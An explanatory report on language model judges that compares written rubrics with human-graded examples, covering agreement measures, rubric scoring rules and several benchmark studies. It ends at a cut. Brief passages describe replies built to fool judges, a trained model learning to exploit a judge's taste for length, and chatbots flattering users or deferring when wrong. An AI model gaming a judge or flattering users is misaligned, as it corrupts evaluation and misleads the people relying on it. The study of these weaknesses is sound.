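# Language model judges guided by written rubrics and judges calibrated on graded examples

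## Language model judges, rubrics and graded examples

A language model judge is a language model that scores the output of another AI system. Its prompt contains a user's question, another model's reply, and the standard for judging it. The judge returns a verdict, which may be a number, a label such as "violation", or a choice between two replies. Some judges are smaller classifiers that read criteria in ordinary language and return only a label. Papers also call these judges autoraters, graders or verifiers. Developers use them mainly because human grading is slow and expensive.

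A judge's standard can be a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, or a set of replies that people have already graded, which the judge tries to match when it grades new ones. The choice matters a good deal when the standard is a policy, meaning a set of written rules that someone has to enforce, because users expect the enforcer to apply a rule the same way each time, and new cases keep arriving that the rule's author never thought of. It is an open question which format gives more consistent verdicts on a policy, and a separate one which format holds up better when the cases or the rules change.

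### Uses and forms of judging

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes judges as proxies for human labellers in both evaluation and training. In evaluation, the judge scores finished outputs so that a developer can compare two models or monitor a product. In reinforcement learning, the score becomes the reward. The model under training (the trained model, from here on) writes replies, a training judge scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If a judge overrates long replies, its rankings will be misleading when it is used for evaluation, and the trained model will learn to write at length when it is used for training.

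The form of the verdict varies too. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes pointwise judging, where the judge scores one reply at a time, from pairwise judging, where it picks the better of two, and listwise judging, where it handles a longer set at once. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), pairwise judging gives the judge something to measure each reply against and tends to agree better with people. But a full ranking requires comparing every pair, because pairwise preferences can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Ranking 100 replies this way takes 4,950 comparisons, instead of 100 pointwise scores, and 9,900 if the developer runs each pair in both orders to cancel the judge's tendency to favour a position.

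Tripathi and colleagues added distractors to replies, meaning features that appeal to a judge without making the reply better. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute (pointwise) scores. However, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* cites work in which pointwise judges were more vulnerable than pairwise judges to adversarial replies, which are written to fool the judge.

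Pointwise judging is preferable for policy compliance because someone enforcing a rule needs to know whether a given reply broke it. A pairwise judge picks a winner even when both replies break the rule.

### One rule in two formats

Take an invented rule for a health chatbot: the assistant may state a medicine's usual dose but must not recommend a dose to a particular user. A user writes that she weighs 60 kilos, has a headache, and wants to know how much ibuprofen to take. As a rubric, the rule might become two criteria, each of which a reply either meets or fails:

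1. Every dose in the reply is a usual dose for a group of people, such as adults.
2. The reply does not tell this user how much to take.

A rubric can also define ordered levels for a criterion, such as 1 to 5, and describe each one. It can give some criteria more weight than others. The next section explains how the separate verdicts combine into one score.

The other format conveys the same rule through graded examples. A graded example is a reply together with the verdict that people gave it.

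| Reply | Human verdict |
|---|---|
| "The usual adult dose of ibuprofen is 200 to 400 mg every four to six hours." | Complies |
| "At 60 kilos you should take 400 mg now and 400 mg again tonight." | Violates |
| "The usual adult dose is 200 to 400 mg. Most adults of your size find that 400 mg works better." | Violates (borderline) |

The first two replies are easy to judge in either format, but the third is harder. Read literally, it meets both criteria, since "adults of your size" is a group and no sentence contains an instruction. But a person with a headache will take it as advice to swallow 400 mg, as the human graders did in this example. A judge with only the rubric could defend either verdict.

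A judge with only the examples has the graders' verdict on that reply but not their reason. They may have objected to "of your size", which ties the dose to this user, or to the nudge towards the higher amount. Suppose the next reply says that many people find the higher end of the range works better, with no mention of size. It complies if the graders objected only to the mention of size, but not if they objected to the nudge. The rubric's author can add a criterion against steering the user towards an amount, but then somebody has to define steering. The collector of examples can add more cases in the hope that together they make the reason clear.

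A few related terms are easy to confuse with graded examples. A reference answer is a model answer to the question, such as the text of the ibuprofen leaflet. It has no grade, so it can help a judge check facts but not decide when stating a dose becomes recommending one. A precedent is a graded example from past enforcement of the policy, such as last month's ruling on a paracetamol reply, that a system retrieves because it resembles the new case. Calibration means fitting a judge to human-graded examples, by any of several methods that a later section describes. This report uses "probability calibration" for the word's other sense in machine learning, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

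### The older question in human grading

Schools and examination boards faced this problem long before language models existed. Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, restated an argument he first made in 1987 about how teachers can share a standard with their pupils. He observed that teachers often recognise fine work when they see it but struggle to describe in advance what they are looking for. He argued that they can convey the standard through descriptive statements and exemplars, but that neither is sufficient alone.

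Sadler's reasons apply fairly directly to judges. Many criteria are what he called fuzzy, such as originality in an essay. They change gradually from one state to another, and the words for them have no fixed meaning outside their context. "Recommend" in the dosing rule is also fuzzy, even though the final verdict is yes or no. Exemplars have the advantage of being concrete, but one exemplar cannot convey a standard, because work of equal quality takes different forms. The more criteria there are, the more exemplars are needed to show which differences matter. Sadler also pointed out that teachers can sort pupils' work first and then describe what distinguishes the groups, so a rubric may itself be a summary of graded examples.

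Sadler was writing about complex work such as essays, designs and performances, and said his theory is less relevant where answers are simply correct or incorrect. Policy compliance falls somewhere between these. Whether a reply contains a number of milligrams is clear from the text, but whether it recommends that amount is often a matter of judgment.

Meadows, Cadwallader and colleagues (2025), in *What do I have to do to get the grade?*, review decades of attempts to close the gap with more detail in school examinations, and side with the critics who think it can't be done. They take an example from Cresswell (1987), a requirement that pupils "use conventional punctuation". This leaves open how many errors are allowed, and whether a pupil who punctuates perfectly but never uses inverted commas should pass. Each answer needs further wording, which raises new questions, so assessment schemes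 grow longer. This argument is about the limits of language, and extra wording could still help a good deal before reaching them.

Adding written descriptions to a rating scale gave mixed results in one small test. In *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, Clark and Rooney (2021) asked experienced handlers and trainers to score video clips of explosives search dogs from 1 to 5 on eleven traits, first with bare numbers and then with a short description of every level. Reliability improved for some traits, such as motivation, stayed about the same for control, and fell for distraction. All the raters used the bare scale first and then scored different clips with the descriptions, so the order or the clips may explain part of the change.

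Large testing programmes train scorers with both written rubrics and graded examples. For the national school assessment in the United States, each scorer's packet contains the scoring guide, a set of anchor papers (pupils' answers that illustrate the score levels), practice sets and qualifying sets, according to *Training Packets* from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). According to NCES's *Practice Sets*, a practice set has 10 to 12 papers, some of them clear examples of a level and some on the border between two. The borderline dosing reply would be an example of the second kind. Buros' *Report on the Scoring of the FCAT Writing Assessment* records that scorers for Florida's state writing test trained for three days and then had to pass a test on essays that a panel of experts had already scored.

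The choice of anchor papers can affect scores even when the rubric stays fixed. In *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment*, raters scored the same writing samples under one rubric but with two sets of anchors, one from a single school grade and the other from three grades. Both the level of the scores and the ranking of the pupils differed between the two sets. Two teams could likewise give their language model judges the same written policy but different graded examples, and end up enforcing different rules.

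Well-chosen examples can also help raters judge tasks other than the ones the examples came from. In *Benchmark rating procedure best of both worlds*, raters scored children's texts by comparing them with a scale of benchmark texts. Their scores varied less between raters and between tasks than holistic or analytic scores did. The same scale worked equally reliably for other writing tasks, at least within one genre. A team with graded replies about ibuprofen would want to know whether those examples also work for judging replies about paracetamol or insulin, or replies to a parent asking about a child.

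### What training does for human raters

The closest human counterpart to calibrating a judge is frame-of-reference training, which employers use to prepare people who rate staff. *Teaching raters to see*, on rater training in the health professions, lists the usual parts of frame-of-reference training: examples of behaviour at different levels of effectiveness, practice ratings with feedback, and discussion of the reasoning behind the ratings. Researchers measure the training's success by how close trainees' scores are to experts' scores.

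Two meta-analyses have pooled the experiments. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) found an average gain in accuracy of 0.83 standard deviations, and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) found 0.50, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). The lower figure deserves more trust because the 2012 analysis included more than four times as many studies, and half a standard deviation is still a solid effect for a short course. The gain varied by measure. One of the largest was in Borman's differential accuracy, which tracks whether a rater's scores rise and fall with the experts' scores, regardless of whether they are too high or too low overall.

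Rosales Sánchez and colleagues give some history relevant to the choice between rubrics and examples. Researchers turned from improving rating scales to training raters because they no longer expected better scales to improve accuracy further. Courses that warned raters about common biases, such as leniency, reduced those biases, but in some studies accuracy also fell.

Frame-of-reference training combines definitions, examples and feedback, so its overall effect doesn't show which of them is responsible. *Rater training*, an experiment in personnel assessment, tested the parts separately against a demanding control group. Repeated practice ratings made raters more accurate, and feedback on the practice increased the gain. The training content made raters agree more with one another, but their scores were no closer to the correct ones than the control group's. Similarly, if a clearer rubric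 makes several judges agree more, that doesn't prove they are right.

### Consistency, agreement and transfer

The warning depends on distinguishing three properties that people often conflate when they call a judge "reliable". Consistency is whether the verdict stays the same when the judge is run again, the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, or a different judge is used. Agreement is how closely a judge's verdicts match those of human raters. Transfer is whether its accuracy holds on new kinds of cases, in new communities, or after the rules change.

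A judge that marks every reply containing a milligram figure as a violation will be consistent across repeat runs, but it will wrongly fail the first dosing reply, which plainly complies. Sadler made the same point about examiners, whose marks can be consistent over time and between colleagues and still be inaccurate.

A judge can agree with human graders on one prompt and still be inconsistent when the prompt changes. With the prompt unchanged, a judge that matched a fixed set of human verdicts on every run would have to give the same verdicts each time. But it may match the human graders closely when the rule says "recommend" and not when it says "advise", though no human grader would treat the two words differently. A test with only one prompt would miss this inconsistency.

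A judge can be consistent and agree well with people on the cases at hand, yet fail to transfer to new ones. For example, a judge's verdicts might depend in practice on whether the reply mentions the user's weight. This works well on the ibuprofen questions, but it fails on a reply that picks a child's dose by age, and it gives no basis for a verdict if the policy changes to let the assistant repeat a dose that the user's doctor has prescribed. Sadler noted that several assessors may agree on an overall judgment for different reasons. Nobody notices the difference as long as the cases stay familiar. Conversely, a judge that is one level too severe on every topic has poor exact agreement with people everywhere, but its behaviour transfers unchanged.

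### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure of a judge, how often it agrees with a human, overstates how good the judge is when violations are rare. Suppose a person and a judge grade the same 100 dosing replies. Each marks 20 as violations, including 12 that both mark.

| | Judge: violation | Judge: complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: violation** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Human: complies** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
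| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 12 + 72 = 84 replies, a raw agreement of 84%. But two raters who each marked 20 replies at random would also agree often. Both would say "violation" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and "complies" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so chance alone yields 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the judge has covered:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

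A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that never reported a violation would have 80% raw agreement on these replies but a kappa of 0.

Kappa depends on how common violations are. If human and judge had each marked 10 replies, with only 2 in common, raw agreement would again be 84%, but chance agreement would rise to 82% and kappa would drop to about 0.11. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between sets of cases with very different violation rates.

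Weighted kappa suits grades with ordered levels because it penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It is the share of pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, missing grades and several types of scale.

Many studies instead report a plain correlation, usually Pearson's r. This can mislead because correlation does not reflect the offset, the average amount by which a judge scores above or below human raters. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points below people. Its correlation with them is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. The study then tested 54 real judges on 1,994 answers, which the judges and three human experts each compared with a reference answer.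 Of the 36 judges that reached a correlation of 0.80, nine failed a further test based on kappa. An offset may do no harm when scores are used to rank models, but when a policy sets a pass mark, it can change which replies pass.

A common rule of thumb, which Han and colleagues also use, calls a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, regardless of how hard the cases are. A better standard is how well people agree with each other on the same cases, since no judge can match two careful graders who split over the third dosing reply. In their study, the average kappa between two humans was 0.801, and 23 judges fell within the normal human range. Four more agreed with the individual experts more closely than the experts typically agreed with each other. That can happen when a judge stays close to the majority view and avoids each person's occasional lapses, though Han and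 colleagues acknowledge that it may instead be a sign of oversimplified judgment.

The standard for comparison also depends on how well the graders are trained. Those experts had studied model gradings, worked through a pilot of 350 tasks and had to reach 80% accuracy before their grades counted. Untrained graders would probably have agreed with each other less, and that lower standard would have made the same judge look better than it was.

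## How a rubric becomes a score, and how well it matches human raters

### From a criterion to a verdict

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses a fairly typical prompt for criteria that a reply either meets or fails. The judge answers "met" if what the criterion describes is present in the reply and "unmet" if it is absent. It can also answer that there is too little evidence to decide, but is told to do so rarely. It gives a short explanation with its verdict. For a criterion with ordered levels, the software lists the level descriptions as numbered options in shuffled order, because judges tend to favour options in certain positions.

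The software also adds its own instructions to the prompt, separate from what the rubric's author wrote. Here they tell the judge to be strict about facts but flexible about wording, not to choose a middle level just because it is unsure, and to pick the lower level when a reply contradicts itself. These instructions apply to every rubric the software runs, and they could make a judge harsher or milder even when the rubric stays the same.

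Developers can call the judge once per criterion or once for the whole rubric. They usually make separate calls to avoid the halo effect, in which a good impression on one trait raises the scores for the others. Psychologists have documented this effect in human raters since 1920. A single call is cheaper, but the saving is smaller than the reduction in calls, because the judge still has to reason about every criterion and explain each verdict. For GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, two low-priced judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, judging the whole rubric at once cost a little over half as much as separate calls.

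Some judges return probabilities, and the developer needs a rule for turning these into a verdict. Suppose the criterion is that a reply is interesting, the levels are no (0), somewhat (1) and yes (2), and the judge gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45. Choosing the most probable level gives "yes", but rounding the average level, 0.15 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.05, gives "somewhat".

Rao and Callison-Burch tried both methods with Jev, a classifier from the company TypeSafe that returns only probabilities. On a set of chatbot turns, the averaging version matched the human level 66.7% of the time and the most-probable version 56.2%. But the two versions also questioned Jev differently, because the averaging version evaluates each level description separately. When the researchers swapped the rules for turning probabilities into a score, most of the advantage stayed with the averaging version's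 probabilities, so how they questioned Jev mattered more than how they calculated the score.

### From verdicts to a score

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses a careful method to weight rubric criteria. The benchmark has 1,100 tasks in law and finance, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria written by professionals, 182 of whom took part. They weighted each criterion by first choosing one of six severity levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a whole number within that level's range. The weights run from −10 to 10. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so a reply that meets one has that fault.

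The invented dosing rule for a health chatbot might become a weighted rubric like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States the usual adult dose | 5 |
| Warns against exceeding the daily maximum | 3 |
| Tells this user how much to take | −4 |

An example reply is "The usual adult dose of ibuprofen is 200 to 400 mg every four to six hours." It states the dose, omits the warning and avoids the fault, so it earns 5 points. Rubrics for other questions have different totals, so the developer has to convert the points to a common scale.

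HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that Arora and colleagues published in 2025, divides the points by the highest total a reply could earn, which is the sum of the positive weights:

score = points earned / positive weights = 5 / (5 + 3) = 0.625

Akyürek and colleagues use this rule for their main results. They average the scores over all prompts and raise the average to zero if it comes out negative. To compare models within one category of criteria, such as risk disclosure, they use a rule that also credits a reply for the faults it avoids. They call it min-normalized scoring, because it measures how far a reply is above the lowest possible total:

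score = (points earned + size of negative weights) / (positive weights + size of negative weights) = (5 + 4) / (8 + 4) = 0.75

If the reply then tells the user to take 400 mg, it loses 4 points. A bare refusal scores 0.

| Reply | Points | HealthBench's rule | Crediting avoided faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the usual dose | 5 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| States the usual dose and tells the user what to take | 1 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 5/12 = 0.42 |
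| Refuses to answer | 0 | 0/8 = 0 | 4/12 = 0.33 |

Under HealthBench's rule, a reply's score depends on whether the rubric's author words a criterion as a fault or as the absence of one. If the author replaces the third criterion with "Does not tell this user how much to take" and gives it a weight of +4, the standard is the same. But the first reply now earns 9 of 12 points, and its score rises from 0.625 to 0.75. Crediting avoided faults gives 0.75 with either wording. It also works for a category that contains only faults, where HealthBench's rule would require dividing by zero.

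Both rules rank the replies to any one question in the same order. But they can rank two models differently when scores are averaged over many questions, because giving credit for avoided faults shrinks the score differences on questions with heavy negative weights.

Under both scoring rules, the reply that breaks the dosing rule scores higher than the refusal, because its 5 points for useful information outweigh the 4-point penalty. This is a weakness when the score is meant to enforce a policy. A developer who wants a violation to be decisive needs either a penalty larger than the total points a reply can gain or a separate count of violations.

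In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count violations of a code of conduct they wrote for chatbots in conversations about users' personal lives. Its requirements include not flattering the user and not claiming to have a human life. They ran 3,147 checks on each model's replies to 969 messages. The best of 26 models, Grok-4.7, failed 13.8% of the checks, but it broke at least one requirement on 32.2% of the messages. Both figures come from the same verdicts. An enforcer wants to know how often a reply breaks the rules, and the higher figure is closer to that.

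The weights also mean that a single verdict can change the total a lot. The borderline reply from the previous section gives the usual dose and adds that most adults of the user's size find 400 mg works better. Under HealthBench's rule, it scores 0.125 if the judge finds a recommendation in it and 0.625 otherwise.

### Agreement with human graders

Akyürek and colleagues tested three candidate judges on 101 tasks. The judges and two experts graded replies from two models, marking each criterion as present or absent. In this test, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with average kappas of 0.605 and 0.603, compared with 0.589 between the experts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower average of 0.535. The researchers chose o4-mini over GPT-4.1 because it cost less.

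Their criteria are unusually easy to apply. Each must test one thing, contain all the information needed for scoring, and be objective enough that most readers would agree on the verdict. One requires an answer about bank liquidity to give at least three numerical early warning triggers, and lists examples. Independent experts who reviewed the finished rubrics endorsed 93.9% of the criteria. Two qualified professionals applying these criteria still disagreed often enough that their kappa was below 0.6.

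HealthBench is larger, with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Akyürek and colleagues report higher agreement in their own check than in HealthBench, both between judges and experts and between experts. They base this comparison on macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives "present" and "absent" equal weight however common each is.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested newer judges on 200 HealthBench replies, using criteria that physicians had validated. The pool excluded every case in which the physicians tied, so wherever only two physicians had graded a case, they necessarily agreed. This inflates the physicians' agreement with each other, which is 98.1% in a simple comparison. On the only 50 verdicts that came from three or more physicians, each physician matched the majority of the others 87.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.75. Jev and three language model judges scored between 73.0%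 and 84.1%, and Perplexity's Decider, another classifier that returns probabilities, scored about 90%. With so few cases, none of these judges differed significantly from the physicians.

The check by Huang and colleagues is closest to policy compliance, because their judge decides whether a reply broke a written requirement. Six annotators labelled 90 replies, with two per reply. Claude Opus 4.6, the main judge, agreed with the annotators at a kappa of 0.71, and they agreed with each other at 0.76. The judge's kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.43 to 0.86.

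A second study used 20 new replies for each of nine requirements. The judge's kappa fell to 0.65, compared with 0.73 between annotators. The results varied widely by requirement.

| The reply must not... | Two annotators agree | Claude Opus 4.6 agrees with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Claim a human life, such as a body or hobbies | 95% | 97.5% |
| Express emotions of its own | 85% | 92.5% |
| Use hooks to prolong the conversation | 95% | 82.5% |
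| Defer to a user who is wrong | 80% | 70% |
| Flatter the user | 90% | 70% |

Each annotator figure comes from only 20 comparisons, so the individual rows are imprecise. Still, two other judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did even worse on flattery, at 65%. To apply the flattery requirement, a judge has to decide whether praise goes beyond what the user's message warrants. The annotators had the same rubric text as the judges, so they probably shared a sense of how much praise is normal, which the text doesn't specify.

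These errors had little effect on the ranking of the 26 models, which was almost the same with any of the three judges (rank correlations of at least 0.96). A judge can thus be good enough to compare models even if it disagrees with people on three in ten flattery verdicts. The errors would matter much more to someone enforcing the code on individual replies.

Agreement was far lower in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a language model to extract research goals and rubrics from scientific papers, then trained another model to write research plans that met them. Their judge counts a criterion as satisfied only if it finds no breach of seven general guidelines in the relevant part of the plan. The guidelines require, for example, a specific solution and no overlooked flaws.

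Twenty-five machine learning experts then assessed plans for 100 goals. They were lenient, passing a criterion if the plan addressed it at all. They judged that the plans met 73.8% of the criteria before training and 79.8% after. A jury of three leading models, using the human study's guidelines, reached a kappa of only 0.297 with the experts' consensus. Goel and colleagues conclude that automated grading is noisy for single plans but still informative on average. The experts' leniency suggests that agreement may also be low because people and model judges differ on what it takes to satisfy a criterion.

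How strictly a judge grades also depends on the model and its instructions. The same researchers found that models small enough to run on their own machines were often too lenient. Telling the judge to list a plan's weaknesses before grading made it stricter and brought it closer to larger models.

### Judges that agree with one another

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether judges disagree with each other, as they would if they differed from people only through random mistakes. They collected 5,003 verdicts from each judge on nine panels, sampled from seven existing benchmarks with human grades. Two panels, the HealthBench replies and a set of students' chemistry answers, have only met-or-unmet criteria. In the other seven, most criteria have ordered levels. Every judge read the same criterion texts, with no graded examples and no tuning.

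The table shows results on the seven ordinal panels for Jev, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agreement figures are weighted kappas, which penalize each disagreement in proportion to the square of the distance between levels. The label is the average human grade, rounded to the nearest level. The offset column gives the range across the four judges.

| Panel | Judges with each other | Judges with labels | One rater with the others | Offset, in levels |
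|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE: English learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 | −1.28 to −0.77 |
| FED-Turn: single chatbot turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.37 to −0.15 |
| FED-Dialogue: whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 | −0.56 to −0.35 |
| HelpSteer2: assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | n/a | −0.48 to −0.26 |
| LFQA: long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 | −0.18 to −0.09 |
| USR Topical-Chat: dialogue replies | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 | about 0 to +0.16 |
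| USR PersonaChat: dialogue replies | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.39 to −0.27 |

On all seven panels the judges agreed with each other more than with the labels, and on six all four judges scored below the human raters on average. The pattern of agreement held when the researchers replaced Jev with the Decider, let the language models judge whole rubrics, asked them to reason for longer, or used a more expensive model from each company.

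On four of the six panels with a human comparison, the judges' kappa with the labels is higher than one rater's kappa with the other raters. But this comparison favours the judges, because the labels average one more rating than the target for a single rater, which makes them less noisy. More strikingly, the judges have a lot in common with each other that isn't in the labels.

The judges' mistakes also overlap. For each ordinal panel, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors that Jev made with the most confidence and checked how the three language models had answered the same cases. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. They estimated that independent errors would have given 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to other cases with the same criterion and label. The overlap is surprising because Jev returns probabilities directly, while the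 language models reason before they answer.

Human disagreement accounts for part of this. On the panels with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors fell on cases where the raters had disagreed. Some of those 62 may be reasonable readings of the criterion rather than errors.

Shared errors limit what a developer can gain by combining judges. The median verdict of four judges was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. The researchers also simulated a cascade, in which Jev decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. This saved money, since the language models cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev. But with the low-priced language models as the second stage, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the correct answers.

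### Conventions missing from the rubric

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the labels reflect conventions that the raters followed but that are missing from the criterion texts. In ELLIPSE, their clearest case, the five levels of the grammar scale differ only in whether errors occur "throughout" or are "many", "some", "minimal", or "few or no", with no definition of how many errors count as "some". The raters had trained on essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, and may have learned to interpret "some" relative to what such students usually write. A judge without that training may compare the essay with a native speaker's writing and score it lower.

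Jev could mostly tell better essays from worse ones, but it graded them too low. Raters' average grades put 36.3% of the ELLIPSE ratings at the top two levels, while neither Jev nor any of the three language models put more than 4.2% there. On grammar, these judges matched the label between 0.4% and 19.0% of the time, compared with 50.4% for a human rater. Yet Jev ranked the essays about as well as one rater did, with the same rank correlation of 0.48. Moving all of Jev's ELLIPSE grades up one level raised its exact matches from 13.4% to 50.4%. The researchers chose this shift after seeing the labels, so the improvement shows what was wrong but isn't a fair test of a fix.

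The two USR panels grade dialogue replies from different collections with the same criterion for how engaging a reply is. On PersonaChat, where raters gave the top level 59.4% of the time, the four judges scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low. On Topical-Chat, where raters gave it 34.7% of the time, the judges scored at most 0.31 levels too low. Raising every grade by one level helped all the judges on PersonaChat and hurt them all on Topical-Chat. The raters may have judged each reply against the others in its collection, which the judges could not do because they saw one reply at a time. But the collections also differ in other ways. For example, Topical-Chat replies draw on supplied facts, and the description of the top level mentions interesting facts.

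Other conventions look more like habits. In LFQA, the top level for factual accuracy requires an answer to be "entirely accurate". Raters gave it to 50 of 120 answers, and Jev to 12 of the 118 it graded. One of the raters' 50 claimed that LED televisions create images with light-emitting diodes. Two of three raters called it entirely accurate despite the written standard, but the judges followed that standard and chose "partially accurate". DeepSeek's explanation noted that these televisions are LCD screens with LED backlighting.

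The reverse happened with a criterion for whether a reply is understandable. Its instructions are to ignore whether the reply is otherwise well formed, but raters still failed replies that contradicted themselves. In one such reply, the speaker says they don't watch a series "but i do n't really watch it". The judges passed it, as the instructions allow.

These cases matter for policy enforcement because low agreement with human labels can have two causes. The judge may lack a convention it should follow, such as the usual standard for learners' essays. Or the human raters may have departed from the written rule, and a judge fitted to their verdicts would do the same. A developer has to decide whether the written rule or the raters' practice is the standard before counting either kind of disagreement as an error.

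The hypothesis remains unproven. Rao and Callison-Burch found their candidate conventions by examining the judges' errors, and they ran no experiment that added a convention to the rubric. For six of the seven panels, they didn't compare their criterion texts with the raters' instructions, which may have already stated some of these conventions. On ELLIPSE, their own wording may have contributed, because they described level 5 of each trait as "native-like facility", a phrase that the original rubric uses only for the overall grade.

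Alternatively, the judges may share a tendency to avoid top grades, or similar training data may have given them similar preferences. Random noise in the labels is a poor explanation, at least for ELLIPSE, because noise would have produced errors both above and below the label, and 99.5% of Jev's errors were below it.

### The Decider and its graded training data

The Decider fits this account less well. It used the same ELLIPSE criteria without examples, and one version matched the labels 51.0% of the time, compared with 51.4% for the human raters and 29.8% for Gemini, the best of the other judges. Raising the Decider's grades by one level made them less accurate, so its scale was already about right.

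Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain the result. Training on graded essays would be an obvious explanation, but the list of training sources includes neither ELLIPSE nor the essay collection it samples. According to the paper's limitations section, the Decider is a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Of its 626,033 training rows, 530,103 come from tasksource, a large collection of labelled datasets, and these include HelpSteer2's human grades. An OpenAI model labelled an undisclosed number of synthetic rows.

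On HelpSteer2, training on human grades probably helped. The Decider's kappa with the labels for factual correctness was 0.49, against 0.18 to 0.30 for the language models. That criterion is written as a fact check, but the human grades closely follow the reply's overall helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.94. A model trained on the grades could learn this pattern, which a judge could hardly infer from the criterion's text. This is some evidence for the conventions hypothesis, though the Decider differs from the other judges in many ways besides its training on this dataset.

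On HelpSteer2, the Decider exactly matched 63.1% of the labels, compared with 54.6% for Gemini. But it wasn't significantly better than always guessing the most common level for each criterion, which would have matched 60.0%.

The Decider also failed to match the raters in some other cases, so learning from one group's grades evidently doesn't teach a judge to grade like every other group. It gave LFQA's top accuracy level to 70 of 117 answers, well above the raters' rate, and on PersonaChat it rated how engaging replies were even lower than most of the other judges did. For the criterion "The system discusses topics in depth", it matched the label 4.0% of the time, as did each of the other four judges, while human raters matched it 58.4% of the time.

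### Criteria that words convey well

Judges agree most with human raters when a criterion describes something a reader can point to in the text. On ELLIPSE, Jev and the three language models did best on cohesion, where the level descriptions mention visible devices such as transitional phrases. They matched the label 35.8% to 44.6% of the time, close to the human rate of 45.3%. On HelpSteer2 they did best on verbosity, the amount of detail in a reply, with kappas of 0.58 to 0.69. No other HelpSteer2 criterion had a kappa above 0.33. Huang and colleagues' annotators show the same contrast, since a claim to have a body or a hobby is visible in the text, but whether praise is excessive depends on how much praise is normal.

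The evidence for this rule is suggestive, and the rule has exceptions. Even on cohesion, the judges' grades were more than half a level too low, and the Decider did best on syntax instead. ELLIPSE has only six traits, and the length of the criterion sentence perfectly predicts Jev's accuracy across them, so the visible devices may not explain that accuracy. Clear rubric text also doesn't help if the raters ignore it, as they did when they failed understandable replies because the replies contradicted themselves.

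In the dosing rubric, "States the usual adult dose" and "Warns against exceeding the daily maximum" should work well, because a judge can find the relevant sentence or see that it is missing. "Tells this user how much to take" works for a direct instruction but not for the borderline remark about adults of the user's size. The rubric's author could replace it with visible signs, such as a mention of the user's weight next to an amount, or praise for one end of the dose range. Rao and Callison-Burch similarly propose a grammar scale for ELLIPSE that names observable features. They also suggest showing judges a sample essay for each level, but they tested neither idea.

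## How graded examples calibrate a judge

A developer with a set of human-graded replies can put some of them in the judge's prompt, use them to fit a formula that corrects the judge's scores, or train the judge on them. Which method helps depends on how the judge's grades differ from people's. Jev, for instance, ranked learners' essays about as well as a single human rater but graded most of them too low. Grades that are too low are fairly easy to correct, but it is much harder to repair a judge that ranks replies differently from people.

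### Errors of scale and errors of order

Two invented judges show the difference. Each has scored five replies from 1 to 5.

| Reply | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human grade | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Harsh judge | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

| Reply | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human grade | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Erratic judge | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Adding one to each of the harsh judge's scores reproduces the human grades exactly. The erratic judge's scores already average 3, as the human grades do, so there is no offset to remove. But it puts four of the ten pairs of replies in the wrong order, and its correlation with the human grades is only 0.3. A formula that always turns a higher score into a higher result can't fix this, because reply G would still come out above reply F.

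A developer can still shrink the erratic judge's errors without making it better at telling good replies from bad ones. The best straight-line correction multiplies each score by 0.3 and adds 2.1, which puts every score between 2.4 and 3.6. The sum of the squared errors falls from 14 to 9.1, but the same four pairs are still in the wrong order. Giving every reply a 3 would do nearly as well, with a sum of 10.

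### Graded examples in the prompt

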